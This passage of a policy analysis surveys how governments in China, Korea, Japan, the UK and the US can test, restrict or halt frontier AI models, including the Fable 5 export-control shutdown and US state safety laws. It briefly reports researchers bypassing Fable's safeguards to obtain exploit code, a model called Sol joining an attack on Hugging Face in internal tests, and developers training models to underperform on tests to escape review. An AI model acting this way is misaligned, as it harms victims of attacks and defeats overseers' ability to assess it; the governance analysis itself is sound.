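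Services offered to the public need a security assessment only if they have "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The final rules don't define this phrase. A chatbot that discusses the news with millions of people clearly qualifies, but a tool that sharpens photographs might not. An earlier draft of the rules would have required every service offered to the public to apply for an assessment (Library of Congress, 2023).

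A company that wants to launch such a chatbot goes through these steps:

1. It tests the service against a national standard, or hires someone to do so, and writes a report.
2. It files the service through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration, and the national office completes the filing.
3. If its product only calls on a model that another company has already filed, the local office registers the product instead.
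4. Once the product is live, the company displays the model's name and its filing or registration number.

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed a filing and 955 applications had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration's notice of 20 November. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* gives totals of 796 and 481 for the end of February. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that these totals are not counts of the models or companies in China.

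The rules call this a filing and mention licences separately, but it works much like an approval, because a company required to file breaks the rules if it launches without doing so. Filing is fairly quick. In Beijing, which had filed 216 large models by February, the average time had fallen to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

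### What the Chinese tests measure

The current standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), took effect in November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei's cloud business were among its drafters. It lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical advice.

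The company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out these risks. The bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The service passes if at least 90% of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks.

At least 400 of the 2,000 questions must therefore concern socialist core values. Three of the eight risks in this group are plainly political: subverting the state, encouraging separatism, and harming national security or the national image. These three account for at least 150 questions, though a cautious company would probably write more. The group also includes terrorism, pornography and false information, which are not political in the ordinary sense.

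A separate test checks which questions the model refuses to answer. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer, and the second set must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". The standard's predecessor, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), required the model to refuse at least 95% of the first set and at most 5% of the second. The chatbot therefore has to give acceptable answers about politics rather than refuse to discuss it.

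No questions about dangerous capabilities are required. The 31 risks do not include expert help with a biological weapon, an autonomous cyberattack or escape from human control. The 2024 document did tell companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons, but it attached no test to that advice. The current standard's requirements do not include the advice.

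If Larkfield took its model to China, a tester could include a question about the virus under "endangerment of the physical or mental health of another". But nothing would require the tester to ask it, and the model could give one dangerous answer and still pass with 90%. Some Chinese developers work on these dangers voluntarily, as Z.AI did in its framework with Concordia AI.

The system still matters for safety because officials already routinely examine services before launch and could add other tests. But the standard's translators at Georgetown University doubt that officials can enforce its stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

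### What Chinese regulators can order

Chinese officials can inspect a service and make the company explain its training data and algorithms. If the service produces illegal content, the company must stop it, correct the model and report the problem. Penalties come mainly from cybersecurity and data laws. Where those laws don't cover a violation, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or set a deadline for corrections. They can suspend the service if the company refuses to make corrections or the case is serious. For a service based abroad, the Cyberspace Administration can have other agencies block access to it.

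Chinese law lets companies challenge official orders in court, but the courts operate under Communist Party leadership. A developer would have little hope of overturning a decision the party cared about.

Enforcement can be very broad. In July 2026 the Cyberspace Administration announced results from the first phase of a national campaign against abuses of AI applications. Officials had acted against more than 14,000 AI products and removed over 6 million pieces of illegal content, according to a newsletter from the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree. There were more than six times as many products as there are services and applications on the two official lists, so most of the products were probably on neither. In late 2025 regulators had focused on impersonation of public figures in livestreamed sales and on missing AI labels, according to Bird & Bird's *China TMT*. These are real harms, but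 a regulator can address them without knowing much about the underlying model's capabilities.

China has no general AI law yet. Its economic planning agency said in July that it would speed up work on one, Merits & Tree reported. The agency repeated this on 3 November and promised safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). Such standards could cover models that the 2023 rules exempt because a company develops and uses them without offering them to the public.

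### South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. Developers of the largest models must identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The computation threshold is 10^26 operations, the same as California's, though a model must also meet other conditions. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and have further duties when they supply AI for "high-impact" purposes such as medical care or loan decisions.

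The Korean ministry can demand documents, inspect a company's premises and order the company to stop or correct a violation. On paper, these powers are more direct than the European Commission's, which mostly consist of requests backed by fines. But the ministry can act only against a breach of the Act, and developers don't need its approval to release a model.

The maximum fine for ignoring an order is 30 million won, or about $20,000. The same maximum applies to a company that fails to tell users about generative AI, and to a large foreign company that fails to appoint a representative in Korea. A $20,000 fine would be 0.001% of Larkfield's annual revenue. The ministry has promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone, so no company should expect a fine before late January 2027. During that time it plans to investigate only exceptional cases, such as those involving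 deaths or serious human-rights violations.

Whether companies obey the ministry's orders will therefore depend mostly on how much they want to stay on good terms with the government. That may be enough to persuade a Korean company that wants public contracts, but it gives an American developer with few Korean customers little reason to comply.

### Japan

Japan's AI law, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no fines. It created an AI policy headquarters, led by the prime minister, and tells companies to cooperate with the government's measures. Officials can study cases in which AI has violated people's rights, then give the companies involved guidance and advice.

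If a company ignores the advice, the government's main remaining tool is to publish what it has learned. The prospect of being named may worry a company that sells to Japanese banks or hospitals, but it would worry an anonymous group running a downloaded model much less. Officials can also apply Japan's ordinary criminal, copyright and data-protection laws where AI is involved, though none of them was written to stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model.

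### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, often before release. Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google give it access under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The institute can tell a developer that its model is dangerous, but it cannot demand access to the model or delay its launch. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told companies not to release systems they couldn't adequately control, but this was also non-binding advice.

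Even the institute's access to frontier models depends on others. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the Trump administration had blocked non-US testing bodies from examining these models, and that Narayan announced in October that the institute had resumed testing them, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

The UK government has refused to give itself an emergency power to switch models off. According to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which summarises a BBC report, the government's reason is that blocking a model in Britain would do little if people could still use or build it elsewhere. This is a good argument when the threat is attackers abroad, but it is less persuasive when a model is failing inside British hospitals, because a domestic block would protect patients whatever other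 countries did.

Ministers have gone further on cybersecurity, tabling an AI amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes very broad powers to inspect AI companies, make developers test their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. The bill could apply to a foreign developer if a British energy company or data centre used its model. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a more modest account, in which the amendment helps the government understand AI security incidents and prevent repeats. The details depend on secondary legislation and a consultation with industry. The bill was still "upcoming" at the start of December, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

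A week before the amendment, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, complained that the government's plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She told ITPro (*UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*) that incident reporting might apply only to operators of essential services. The amendment appears to address part of her criticism, if ministers use it as Smith expects.

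British ministers may not want to require AI developers to allow tests. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued against forcing developers by law to allow independent testing, because Britain might lose access to models from the United States and China. He said in Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* that having "no one to regulate" is as bad as having every company and no regulation. His argument is hard to reconcile with a bill that would let ministers require tests, unless they intend to use the power only where essential services are at risk.

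The fear of losing access has some basis. Smith cites GovAI research that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, compared with the United States. But Britain has no dedicated AI statute, so other things must be delaying releases there. The EU's extra four percentage points seem a fairly small sacrifice for enforceable rules, though delaying one important cybersecurity model could do more harm than a typical delay.

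A UK bill introduced by the Labour MP Alex Sobel would ban superintelligent AI, which it defines as AI able to damage national security by displacing or evading human authorities. It would also restrict the "precursors" of such AI and commit the UK to seeking an international ban. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). It was due for its second reading on 13 November, but it lacked government support, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described much further progress as unlikely. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has separately called for an AI bill.

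### International bodies and the US-China talks

The British government prefers an international agreement. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to use the UK's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on AI in 2027. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by 10 Downing Street, he proposes that people should be able to intervene when AI goes wrong, that developers should report incidents quickly, and that independent experts should check how developers manage risks. The G20 has no power to enforce such a compact, so each government would have to write it into its own law.

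The Council of Europe's convention on AI is more binding because it is a treaty, but it binds states. The Council, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. A state that ratifies it must make sure that AI used by public authorities respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The state can apply the treaty's obligations to private companies or address the risks in some other way. States need not apply the treaty to their national security activities. Ratifying states must consider whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but the treaty creates no body that could impose one on a developer.

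The UN Security Council can give states binding orders, but the United States and China, where the leading developers are, can each veto them. In July 2026 governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization. China has promoted it mainly as a forum for cooperation and development, so it is unlikely to issue binding orders soon. CSIS observes that the series of summits that began in Britain in 2023 has moved away from safety. The 2025 meeting in Paris was called the "AI Action Summit" and the 2026 meeting in India the "AI Impact Summit".

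The United States and China have begun to talk directly about AI. After a summit in September 2026, the US announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing incidents, Axios reported. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed the subject again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026). China said the two countries should keep AI under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks.

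These are political statements and do not bind any company. The incident channel may prove the most useful result, because a government that learns early about an escaped agent can use its own powers against the developer.

### A proposal for an international authority

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. Governments would agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI, and the organisation would check whether each country had adopted and enforced them. The proposal draws partly on civil aviation, where an international body audits each country's safety oversight but leaves the country to license its own airlines.

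Certified countries would enforce the system through trade restrictions. They would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involved AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries specialised chips. If Larkfield launched its model unsafely, the organisation would threaten to withdraw the United States' certificate instead of contacting Larkfield. The American government would then have a strong reason to stop the launch. States would not have to let foreign officials command their companies, which few would accept.

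The main objection to the plan is that it needs the United States and China, the two countries with the most to lose from it. If the United States stayed out, certified countries would have to stop buying American products made with AI, which will soon include most American products. Britain would be unlikely to do that, since it is already reluctant to require a test in case it loses access to American models. The threat of a boycott might work against a small country that sheltered a reckless developer, but it would work against the United States or China only if each was already willing to accept inspection in order to have the other inspected.

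Even then, inspectors would have to detect secret training runs, and a regime for civilian AI would not cover military projects. Controlling chip sales is the most practical part of the plan, because few companies make the most advanced chips and the United States already restricts who can buy them.

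## The US executive: export controls and pre-release review

No US statute lets an official approve or block an AI model before its release. In June 2026 President Trump set up a voluntary review of the most capable models. Ten days later his Commerce Department used export-control law against two Anthropic models, and that evening Anthropic switched them off for every customer.

### Executive Order 14409

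Trump created the review in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which the White House published on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. A model whose cyber capabilities cross a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, makes the final decision on which models qualify, after consulting the White House's cyber and science advisers and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency.

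A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. Officials can help choose those partners. A draft of the order had proposed 90 days of access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The review comes before even a limited release, when the developer can still change its plans easily. But the order doesn't provide for any decision at the end, so the developer can release the model even if officials tell it the model is dangerous.

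The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so Larkfield's model, which can help a novice make a biological virus, would escape review if it were poor at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would attract attackers.

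Section 3 of the order, which sets up the review, states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. That limit applies only to Section 3, and a later clause preserves all powers that other laws give federal agencies. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export-control law without breaching the order. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court.

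### The Fable 5 shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share an underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

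Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. Fable identified several software vulnerabilities for them and wrote code showing how to exploit one. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official told Axios that after the government learned of the researchers' report, officials tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the models. The official said the model should stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which might take a few weeks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) quotes a senior White House official describing export controls as "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

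The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to obtain a licence before supplying either model to any other country or to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that officials feared that military intelligence in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic reportedly had about 90 minutes to comply.

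The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An IP address can suggest where someone is but not their nationality, and the letter also covered foreigners in the United States. The only safe way to comply was to suspend both models for everyone.

Transformer argues that the government wanted this result and knew its order would produce it. The official's wish to keep the model locked down supports that reading but doesn't prove it. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect citizenship data, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). If developers learn to check citizenship reliably, a similar order would leave Americans with access, including any American criminals.

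### Anthropic's objections and the restoration

Anthropic complied but called the order a misunderstanding. It said the letter gave no specific details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work. No developer can yet make safeguards that resist every attempt to bypass them, so Anthropic warned that applying this standard to every developer would halt nearly all new releases.

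Anthropic's later tests supported the complaint about this weakness. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the one exploit demonstration. According to the Atlantic Council, more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter. The government did not publish the counterargument it could have made, that a minor failure in a much stronger model is a warning of worse ones.

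Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July, saying it rested on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department. Yet Anthropic says the center's researchers tested Fable's safeguards before and after the company improved them, and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Without a published assessment, outsiders can't tell how the same department concluded that the model needed a worldwide restriction.

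The restrictions ended in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic supply Mythos to approved organisations and their foreign employees, and let Anthropic's own foreign staff use it, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

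In return, Anthropic promised to look actively for security risks, work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke these commitments, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). The law firm points out that his letter did not define what would justify reimposing them.

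Anthropic separately offered government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, prompt warnings about serious failures, and computing power for research. Some of this continued earlier work. The Atlantic Council adds that Mythos stayed limited to approved US organisations, so the government now had a say in choosing customers, which Anthropic had previously done itself. These arrangements fall between a promise and an order, because Anthropic agreed to them while its main new product was off the market.

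### What an "is informed" letter can do

Export controls normally work through published rules about goods, destinations and users. The Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler's agency, can also notify a single company, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence for a particular product. HSF Kramer notes that the bureau has sent such letters to the chipmaker Nvidia about sales to China. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not require the formal agreement of the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. This lets the bureau act quickly, but it also leaves out officials who might have objected.

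Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the Anthropic letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a product will reach military intelligence users in certain countries. The letter covered Anthropic's staff in the United States because the "deemed exports" rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as exporting it.

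Both grounds look vulnerable. Someone who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not a copy of the model, and according to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, it is unsettled whether the developer has exported anything. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote use of cloud software as outside its rules so long as no technology or source code was transferred. Mayer Brown also points to a bill in Congress that would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters think the bureau lacks that power now. The military-intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while the letter covered all foreigners.

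A narrower argument for the government is that if a model writes working attack code for a foreign user, the answer itself might be controlled technology, even if access to the model is not. But that argument would support restricting certain answers better than restricting all use.

A company would take a serious risk by testing these arguments through disobedience. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties in his letter, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), a repost of a Bloomberg report. Under the 2018 Act, a wilful violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The civil penalty can reach $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher. The department can also ban a company from exporting. Larkfield could treat California's fine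 as a business expense, but a wilful violation of the 2018 Act could send its chief executive to prison.

Suing is also difficult. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. A challenger would generally have to show that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued, arguing in part that the order exceeded the government's statutory authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion.

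Anthropic did not sue over the letter, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over being designated a supply chain risk. HSF Kramer suggests that companies in this position may do better to negotiate than to sue. That is probably good advice for a company losing revenue every day, but if every company follows it, no court will decide whether the executive has this power.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary scheme

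OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone in June. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, it instead launched the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. It did so at the administration's request, which Sam Altman publicly called "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

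No law required OpenAI to wait, and there is no sign that it received an export-control letter. The company may have had its own reasons to stay on good terms with Washington. But it had just seen a competitor lose its best models in an evening, which the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, reasonably treats as an implicit threat. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's order.

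The review is legally voluntary, but a developer that skips it risks a letter with a deadline of a few hours. Taking part may not be enough either. Anthropic had let the government test Fable before the launch, but officials say it refused a later request to pause. The lesson for other developers is to show officials the model and also wait when asked. This is close to a licensing system, except that officials don't have to give reasons for refusing a release.

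Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants this arrangement to last. OpenAI said that this kind of government access process should not become "the long-term default", and both companies were pressing for a settled procedure by late June, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic wants a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process.

The pressure is also more effective on releases than on earlier stages of development. Less than two weeks after the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for general use, OpenAI disclosed that Sol, a version of the model, had taken part in the July attack on Hugging Face during internal tests. Officials had earlier limited GPT-5.6 to trusted customers but had done nothing about what it might do inside OpenAI.

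### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation has more experience testing frontier models than the officials who restrict them, but it has no power to restrict them. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory, and began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that these agreements did not make the test results public or cover every frontier developer.

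Only another agency can turn the center's findings into an order. The executive order assigns the classified benchmark to the NSA and gives NIST only a consulting role, through the Commerce Secretary.

In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, an article about a separate voluntary accord that companies signed in September, Sanger (2026) calls the center "a bit player" and contrasts it with Britain's much larger institute. The Atlantic Council describes the center as underfunded and without a confirmed director, and proposes that it do the safety reviews and that the export-control bureau act only on its written findings. This would be a real improvement, because the people who judge the danger would have to put their reasons in writing before the people with the power to punish could act. The NSA would probably still have to help, since a standards laboratory may not know what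 foreign intelligence services are capable of.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. On 3 August, an official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The same day, five senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict models, which laws it relied on and how a company could challenge a decision. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days.

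By September, large developers had seen the framework, but most open-source developers had not. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that a coalition of groups from the left and right wanted it published. Large companies that have read the rules can plan their tests and launch dates around them, while small ones have to guess and may not learn that their model is covered until an official contacts them.

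The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain, whose AI Security Institute had just regained access to American frontier models. The White House does not appear to have published the framework by early December.

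Officials have a good reason to keep part of the review process secret, because publishing detailed test questions could help attackers, or help developers train a model to do badly on the test and so escape review. But this doesn't justify hiding who makes a decision, how much notice a company gets, or how it can object. Officials could publish those rules without revealing anything about cyberattacks.

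### Whether the emergency action was justified

The best argument for the June order is speed. Fable had been on sale for three days and, by Anthropic's account, had reached hundreds of millions of people. If its safeguards had failed, attackers could have done permanent damage while officials collected better evidence. A mistaken suspension would cost money and cause inconvenience, but the government could lift it. No other authority could have acted that evening. The European Commission's enforcement powers had not yet taken effect, and California's Attorney General cannot halt a launch under SB 53.

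Some strong critics accept part of this. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Transformer says private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears. The attack on Hugging Face a few weeks later strengthened the general case for an emergency power, although it involved a different company and a different kind of failure.

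Without public criteria, it is hard to tell an emergency from an overreaction. Older models that could reproduce Amazon's results stayed on sale throughout, so either they were also too dangerous or the government had a concern it did not disclose. Such a concern might have been justified, but companies cannot plan around it and Congress cannot judge it.

Anthropic also had no formal appeal. It got its models back by negotiating privately with the government, which could keep them offline for as long as it liked. Customers had no part in the talks. The Glasswing partners lost access too, so defenders were without a tool for two weeks. The five senators worried that, in the longer term, unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models with downloadable weights.

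The same power could serve political ends. Trump's administration had been fighting Anthropic for months, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether safety concerns or dislike of the company explained the order. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told The Register that the trusted-partner system could become a weapon against companies in conflict with the administration. The Center for American Progress describes a hypothetical case in which officials give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election but deny it to the Democrats. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. OpenAI also had to hold back a model despite its better relations with Washington, which is evidence that the feud alone doesn't explain the June order. However, the government threatened Anthropic with prosecution and only made a request to OpenAI.

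Emergency powers can also discourage developers from reporting problems. Anthropic has promised to tell the government about security failures, and the department that receives its reports can take its models away again. A developer that searches hard for weaknesses will have more to report than one that doesn't. The Atlantic Council therefore recommends that the threshold for review not depend on what companies volunteer.

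Competitors have the opposite incentive. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns about Fable with the White House before the order. Kessler would neither confirm nor deny this. Amazon's researchers may have found a flaw that officials needed to know about. But if a company's report can get a competitor's model pulled from the market within hours, someone needs to check the evidence first.

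The Atlantic Council proposes three limits on emergency orders. Officials would have to make a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, send it to congressional committees within 48 hours, and renew the order with new evidence after 30 days. The notice and renewal requirements seem easy to meet, and neither would have prevented action on 12 June. Requiring a finding of ongoing harm is too strict, because officials could not act until the first attack had begun. A written finding of serious and imminent danger would be better. The administration could adopt such limits today, but the next one could drop them, so lasting rules would need legislation such as the bills now before Congress.

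### Other federal powers

The Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept and prioritise government contracts for national defence. In February, Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions. The Act also lets the government demand information from industry. Biden relied on it in October 2023, when *Executive Order 14110* (2023) required developers of the largest models to report on their training, their protection of model weights and their safety test results. Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office, but a later president could restore the reporting duty without Congress. The Act is much better suited to obtaining a model, or information about it, than to keeping one off the market.

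The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, lets a president who declares an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. This might let the president cut off a model's foreign customers. But the Act exempts "informational materials", and a developer would argue that a chatbot's answers qualify.

Kessler's bureau can also ban technology from companies with ties to foreign adversaries, as it did in 2024 with the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky. It could ban a Chinese chatbot this way, but not one from an American developer without such ties. CISA can order civilian agencies to secure their systems, but it cannot order private developers to do so. In his June order, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, but such prosecutions don't take the model off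 the market.

Larkfield would be vulnerable to an "is informed" letter if it could not tell foreign users from American ones. If it checked citizenship and sold only to Americans, none of these powers would clearly let an official stop the launch.

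## US state laws on frontier developers

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but three states have. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and most of Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three let a developer write its own safety framework, then require the developer to follow it. A state official can seek a penalty if it doesn't, but none of the Acts gives anyone the power to stop a release.

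### How a company's policy becomes a legal duty

The framework that SB 53 requires must cover ten subjects, according to AGORA's copy of the Act. They include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before a launch or extensive internal use. The company must describe its approach to each subject, but the Act sets no minimum standard. For example, the company must explain how it uses outside testers, but it could lawfully write that it seldom uses them.

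Suppose Larkfield's framework promises not to release a model that can help a novice make a virus until its filters block such requests. If Larkfield breaks that promise, SB 53 lets the Attorney General sue for a penalty by comparing the launch with the framework. Without the Act, the breach would mainly damage Larkfield's reputation. If Larkfield had promised only to "consider appropriate safeguards", it would probably win the lawsuit. The Act also bars large developers from making materially misleading statements about whether they follow their frameworks, unless they made the statements reasonably and in good faith.

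This design spares legislators from having to specify good safety testing for a technology that changes every few months. But it gives companies an incentive to make vague promises, because precise ones carry more legal risk.

The first public accusation under SB 53 involved this kind of vagueness. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had broken its framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cyber risk, and the group said OpenAI had not applied the required safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI replied that the cyber threshold alone did not trigger those safeguards, but conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". SB 53 has no rule on whether a judge should read an ambiguous promise against the company that wrote it.

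### When the company changes the policy

A developer can change its framework at any time without the state's permission. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Larkfield could therefore drop its promise about viruses on Monday, launch on Tuesday, and publish the new text and its justification three weeks later. It would still have to publish a summary of its risk assessments at launch, and it would presumably remain liable for any breach before the change. New York and Illinois have the same 30-day rule, which is looser than Anthropic's own policy of publishing a new version by the day it takes effect.

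The main restraint is that developers must publicly explain changes to their frameworks. This should discourage changes that executives would be embarrassed to defend, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both openly loosened their frameworks and defended the changes.

### How the three laws compare

The three Acts share most of their wording, including California's thresholds for computation and revenue. The table compares the rest, using AGORA's text of SB 53, the final RAISE Act from the New York State Senate, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315 as enacted).

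| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
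| Who can sue for the penalty | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |
| Whistleblower rights in the Act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | From 2028 |

In all three states, a developer must also warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

A developer below the revenue threshold has lighter duties. It must publish basic information about each new model, report incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it needs no framework, and the penalties for breaking these rules apply only to large developers. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had no revenue could train the world's most capable model without risking these penalties. A subsidiary of a large company could not avoid them this way, because its affiliates' revenue counts toward the threshold.

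California gives whistleblowers the strongest protection. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can order temporary relief that stays in force during an appeal, and can make the company pay her legal fees if she wins. But these rights belong only to staff whose job includes dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who came across such a risk by accident would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

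Illinois also forbids retaliation against safety staff, but its Act lacks California's rules on proof and court orders and creates no private right to sue. An employee there would probably have to use the state's general Whistleblower Act. New York's frontier law does not protect whistleblowers, who must rely on the state's other employment laws.

### Illinois's audits

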